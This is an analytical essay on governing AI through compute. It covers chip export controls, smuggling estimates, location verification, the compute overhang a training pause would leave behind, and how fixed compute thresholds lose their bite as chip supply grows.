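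Controls on chipmaking tools can affect machines already in fabs by restricting their servicing. The machines need regular maintenance, and many chipmakers depend on the manufacturer for it. An early draft of the MATCH Act would have banned ASML from servicing restricted tools in China, but negotiators changed the ban to a requirement for American permission. Any such rule needs cooperation from the Netherlands and Japan, where the toolmakers are based. ASML has reason to object, since it expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year.

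### Enforcement in a shortage and in a glut

In a shortage, suppliers already decide who gets chips. Chiam and colleagues call TSMC the "kingmaker" among companies competing for its 3-nanometre wafers. TSMC favours AI customers because their large chips earn it more money and because the big AI developers have committed to buying compute for years ahead.

A chip export ban costs suppliers little when chips are scarce. If TSMC can make only so many wafers, a chip that Nvidia can't sell in China goes to a customer elsewhere, and total output stays the same. In a glut, the same ban would leave factories idle, giving chipmakers a much stronger reason to oppose it. They sometimes oppose bans during shortages too. At a hearing in December, Senator Jim Banks told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against an earlier version of his bill. Huang said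 he didn't recall the comment.

Scarcity also lets suppliers set conditions. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia will require neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to install software that verifies where their Nvidia chips are. One reseller said his company would gladly adopt the tool if it helped his customers get approval. Buyers could refuse more easily if they had plenty of other chips to choose from.

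But scarcity raises the reward for breaking the rules. When even old chips rent at high prices, a chip is worth more to buyers who can't get one legally, and resellers can make more by supplying them. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, which is supposed to get none. At 1–1.5 kilowatts each, that would be 1–1.5 million H100-equivalents, or around 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2026.

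Nanos and colleagues draw part of their evidence from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. This gap overstates smuggling, because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it shipped them, and because the category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. Stronger evidence is that the servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000–450,000 on average, which Nanos and colleagues say only AI servers do. They sell data on chip supply, so they benefit when the subject gets attention, but Huang himself acknowledged at the hearing that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

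Location checks would help, within limits. Nvidia's software now monitors just over 100,000 chips. Even if each were three times as powerful as an H100, they would make up less than 1% of the world's AI compute. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia has given no start date for the new requirement, and that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in, but not near a border such as the one between Singapore and Malaysia, which are less than a mile apart in places. The imprecision matters less in Hong Kong, because American rules treat it and the places around it as part of China.

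The Chip Security Act lets the Commerce Department choose between location checks, audits and other methods. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that the bill requires only "periodic" audits. If owners can predict when inspectors will come, they can move chips back before the visit, which is why nuclear inspectors make some visits at short notice.

A glut would cause a different problem, because owners who had bought too many chips would sell them, and many of those would be older chips without tracking features. Something like this may already be happening on a small scale. After the November rule, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the new list. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, Nanos and colleagues report, and banks have paused loans for related projects.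 Used chips could therefore move from owners that regulators know about to owners they don't, when low prices make them easy to buy.

Whether chips are scarce also matters for governments that want to give universities or public-interest projects more compute, as the US and UK do through national AI research programmes. During a shortage, a subsidy mostly raises prices and moves chips from one user to another, whereas during a glut it would bring idle chips into use.

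### A pause in training doesn't stop the fabs

Some people concerned about AI risk want governments to pause the training of more powerful models. A pause would not by itself affect chipmakers. TSMC would finish the wafers it had started, memory makers would fill their contracts, and most of the chips due in the next two years would still arrive because customers had already ordered them.

Developers would use those chips to run existing models for customers, and some might run small experiments. But they could switch the chips back to training when the pause ends. The computing power that builds up during the pause is often called a compute overhang.

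Suppose a pause starts at the end of 2026 and lasts two years. The table shows how much larger the world's stock of AI compute would be when the pause ends.

| Chip output during the pause | Growth in the stock |
|---|---|
| Falls to half the 2026 level | 1.6× |
| Stays at the 2026 level | 2.3× |
| Grows 2.1× a year | 5.1× |
| Grows 2.5× a year | 6.5× |

If software progress also continued at 3.5× a year, the same chips could do about 12 times as much effective training as before. On the fastest path, developers could then start a training run with about 80 times the effective compute they had at the start of the pause. Without the pause, they would have reached that level in steps over two years, with time to study the models in between.

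This argument concerns how to end a pause and doesn't rule one out. The two years could be valuable if safety researchers used them well, and software research would probably slow if developers couldn't test ideas at full scale. Demand for chips might also fall, because part of it comes from developers planning larger training runs. Suppliers can reduce output quickly when they have to, as Micron did in 2023. Even if they did, the stock would keep growing, as the first row shows.

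To prevent the overhang, a government could limit chip sales or installations, which would start to work within months. A limit on new fabs would act too slowly to matter in a two-year pause. The government could also raise the permitted size of training runs gradually after the pause, but it would have to know where the chips were.

Stopping chip production makes it harder to get tracking features onto the world's chips. If the world's compute grew 2.5× a year and every new chip had to carry a tracking feature, about 60% of compute would have one after a year. If production then stopped, that share would rise only as old chips wore out. To raise it faster, a government would need either to keep production going for another year or two, which would enlarge the overhang, or to inspect the old chips in person.

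### Fixed compute thresholds

Growth creates a different problem for compute thresholds, because a fixed number of operations that only a few exceptional models exceed today will later cover many ordinary ones. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how many notable models, meaning ones that were state of the art, widely cited or otherwise important, would pass $10^{26}$ operations. The first to do so was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025.

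The projection first estimates the size of each year's largest training run from spending, computing power per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumes that the year's other models are distributed below that maximum as they have been since 2010. Spending on the largest cluster is assumed to level off at $30 billion in the conservative case, reach $200 billion by 2030 in the middle case, and reach $1 trillion in the aggressive case.

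| Models above $10^{26}$ operations | Conservative | Middle | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

These are projections from May 2025. They leave out unannounced models and count all versions trained from one base model as a single model, though a law might count each version separately.

A slowdown in chip supply would only partly help policies that use thresholds based on the size of training runs. In the middle case, the largest run grows about 4.6× a year, so a threshold set at its size would fall to 1% of the largest run in three years. If runs grew 2.1× a year, this would take about six years. But the number of models above the threshold would keep rising because other developers would catch up. Even in the conservative case, that number increases sixfold in three years.

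Raising the threshold to $10^{27}$ operations would give regulators about a year, and over 100 models would pass it by 2030 in the middle case. A threshold that rose with the largest training run would keep the number of models manageable for longer. Epoch AI expects about 11 models in 2030 to use more than a tenth as much compute as the largest run, with a range from 3 to 56. Regulators could closely examine 11 models, but not several hundred.

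A moving threshold has a serious drawback, though, because a model doesn't become safer when a larger one appears. Better software makes this worse by reducing the computation needed to train an equally capable model. If software improves 3.5× a year, a model that takes $10^{27}$ operations to train today would need only $10^{26}$ in under two years, or in 1.4 to 3.9 years using Epoch AI's range of estimates for software progress. A fixed threshold therefore covers too many models and still misses some that are as capable as those it was meant to catch. Regulators could use a moving threshold to decide which models to examine first, then test what each model can do.

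### The case against governing through chips

Critics argue that compute governance gives governments too much power, since nearly everyone depends on computers. They also warn that reporting rules for cloud companies could expose customers' private work, that a database of who owns which chips would attract spies and thieves, and that the wrong people could gain control of features that switch off chips remotely. Large AI companies might also welcome licensing rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow.

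Sastry and colleagues take these risks seriously but argue that the rules should cover only the largest AI data centres, not consumer devices. In 2024 they estimated that renting enough compute for a run of $10^{26}$ operations would cost at least $100 million. On their assumptions about an H100's speed and how much of it a training run can use, such a run takes about 94 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $225 million at the $2.40 an hour that some AI labs were paying in early 2026. No hobbyist and very few universities could afford that, although newer chips make it cheaper. This argument is weaker for the November rule, whose limit of about 760 H100s would cover fairly small data centres.

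Honest companies bear a burden too. A reseller with customers in Malaysia, who said he supported the aim, told Martin that clients who had already passed background checks now had to go through "an entirely new layer of compliance". If a licence takes several months during a shortage, the customer may lose its place in the queue for chips, so the delay can do far more harm than the paperwork.

Critics also doubt that compute is a good enough measure of a model's danger. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than $10^{23}$ operations to train. In 2023 researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for about $200 on a single chip. Sastry and colleagues accept that chip rules can't reach work on that scale. But they argue that the most capable general models will still need very large amounts of compute, so a few developers will have them first,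 and governments can use the time to prepare for wider access. Their argument depends on more compute continuing to produce better models. If AI researchers can improve software quickly with the chips they already have, controls on new chips will matter much less.

The objection most relevant to supply is that export controls push countries to build their own supply chains, and the controls lose their effect once those countries can make the chips themselves. China responded to the American controls with its own export controls on raw materials for chipmaking. Critics took Huawei's 7-nanometre phone chip in 2023 as a sign that the American controls were speeding up Chinese chipmaking. Defenders reply that China had been working towards independence long before the controls began in 2022.

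Both can be true. The lead times give some idea of how long the leverage might last. Patel expects China to have only a few working EUV tools by 2030. If Chinese toolmakers then need even half the time ASML took to get from a working light source to high-volume production, tool controls could keep much of their force until the mid-2030s. Chip controls would weaken sooner if China made enough 7-nanometre chips to compensate for each chip's lower performance.
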